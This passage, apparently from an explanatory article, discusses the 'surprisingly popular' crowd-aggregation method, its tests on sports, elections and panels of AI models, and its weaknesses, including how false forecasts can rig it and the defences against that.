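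The Dawid–Skene method (see "Weighting raters by their track record") also estimates accuracy without an answer key, but it starts from the majority's answers. McCoy and Prelec's model can select a minority's answer as correct because it also uses forecasts. Without the forecasts, its results were almost identical to those of majority voting.

### Tests on sports and elections

Later studies tested whether the method could predict future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that it beat every alternative they tried. After they corrected a coding error in a corrigendum, the method's score fell from 174 to 170 correct predictions out of 256, slightly below that of a majority vote of the same self-described experts.

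The method can overturn a sensible majority when the minority answer is slightly more popular than forecast. In one of their games, only 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average forecast was that 20% would, so the method chose the Browns, who lost.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies and tested participants' knowledge.

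| Events and participants | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Same games, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Same elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Same elections, participants with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
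| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better than majority voting among people who had demonstrated their knowledge, but slightly worse among people who only claimed to have it. The gain among the best-informed football students was two and a half games, with ties counting as half. Predicting a game is also harder than spotting a wrong dose, because no group of participants knows the result in advance.

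### Panels of AI models

AI models can supply answers and forecasts much more cheaply than people, so researchers have tried the surprisingly popular method on panels of models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected repeated answers from five open models to questions about facts, common sense, expert-level topics and future events. They also asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. Neither the surprisingly popular method nor the other voting rules they tested consistently improved accuracy.

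On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the models were usually wrong, so the method had many majorities to correct. But the answer that was *less* popular than predicted was correct 80% of the time. The sample is small, and choosing this answer did no better than chance on the other question sets. The researchers conclude that these panels rarely contain a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted. Models often make the same mistakes, and these models were better at predicting one another's answers than at answering correctly.

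In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to preference training, in which four models choose the better of two AI answers. They inferred the models' forecasts from how often the models had agreed on other questions, instead of asking for them. They proved that if every model is better than chance and errors are independent, the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular method. When the majority is usually right, subtracting its expected support tends to penalize the correct answer.

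The experiments only partly agreed with the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, majority voting was more accurate for all 16 panels. On UltraFeedback, a set of paired AI answers, the surprisingly popular method was more accurate for 15 of the 16, by up to about three percentage points. Ties may explain some of this, because four models choosing between two answers often split evenly, and inferred forecasts can break these ties better than chance. The "correct" preferences in UltraFeedback come from another AI model, so a higher score there doesn't prove that the method found factual errors.

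In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular method and related methods were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but their confidence estimates matched their accuracy better, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower. Liu therefore recommends using them to estimate how uncertain a verdict is, not to choose the verdict.

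### Rigging the result with false forecasts

The method grew out of the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that Prelec published in 2004. Like peer prediction, it pays raters without an answer key. A rater's answer earns

ln(actual share of raters giving that answer / predicted share),

and the rater earns more for an accurate forecast. In the dose example, "no" earns ln(35/18.5), or about 0.64, and "yes" loses about 0.23. (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the forecasts, which changes these figures only slightly.) In a large group, raters who expect everyone else to be honest do best by being honest too.

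Prelec and colleagues recommend these payments for controversial questions because, without them, raters who know the rule could help an answer by forecasting that few people will choose it. In the dose example, a "yes" voter who forecasts 85% adds 0.15 to the total, but one who forecasts 0% adds 1. If 20 of the 65 "yes" voters agree to forecast 0%, the total rises by 17, from −16.5 to 0.5, and the wrong dose wins although nobody has changed their vote. One person could get the same result with 17 fake accounts that vote "yes" and forecast 0%.

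Overstating the forecast has less effect here. A "no" voter who forecasts 100% instead of 75% changes the total by only 0.25, because the honest forecast is already high. So when everyone expects a large majority, false forecasts protect the majority more easily than they undermine it.

Fake accounts can still make a wrong minority answer win. Suppose a dose is correct, 80 of 100 raters say so, and raters forecast on average that 70% will say "yes". "Yes" then gets 10 more votes than forecast. Each fake account that votes "no" and forecasts 100% "yes" reduces that margin by 1, so 11 accounts are enough to reject the correct dose. Under majority voting, the attacker would need 61.

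The truth serum pays raters less for such lies. If 65% of raters say yes, a rater who forecasts 1% earns about 2.2 less for the forecast than one who forecasts 85%, assuming the two parts of the payment have equal weight. As with peer prediction, this deters only raters who care about the payment. Developers could also use the median forecast. In the dose example, 20 liars would lower the median only to 75%, and "no" would still win.

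The experiments above didn't test raters who were trying to rig the result, so they don't show how often people would lie about their forecasts or how well payments would prevent lying.

### Tastes, lone experts and mistaken minorities

The method needs a question with a correct answer. Suppose 35% of raters prefer dry prose, but raters predict, on average, that only 20% will. The method would choose dry prose for everyone, only because raters had underestimated its popularity. Asking raters which answer they prefer would also mix tone with accuracy, so a developer has to ask about the dose separately, and must already suspect that it matters.

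A very small group of experts can still lose. Suppose only the ten pharmacists say that the dose is wrong, and they forecast that 85% of raters will say it is right. The pharmacists' answer wins only if the other 90 raters forecast more than about 90.6% on average. If those raters expect slightly more disagreement and forecast 88%, the majority's wrong answer wins.

A mistaken minority can also win. Suppose the dose is right, but ten believers in a quack remedy reject the dose and forecast that 85% of raters will accept it. If the other 90 raters have never heard of the remedy and forecast 95%, the believers win. If they know about the remedy and forecast 90%, the correct dose wins, because they expected the believers' votes. The method therefore works better against well-known misconceptions than obscure ones.
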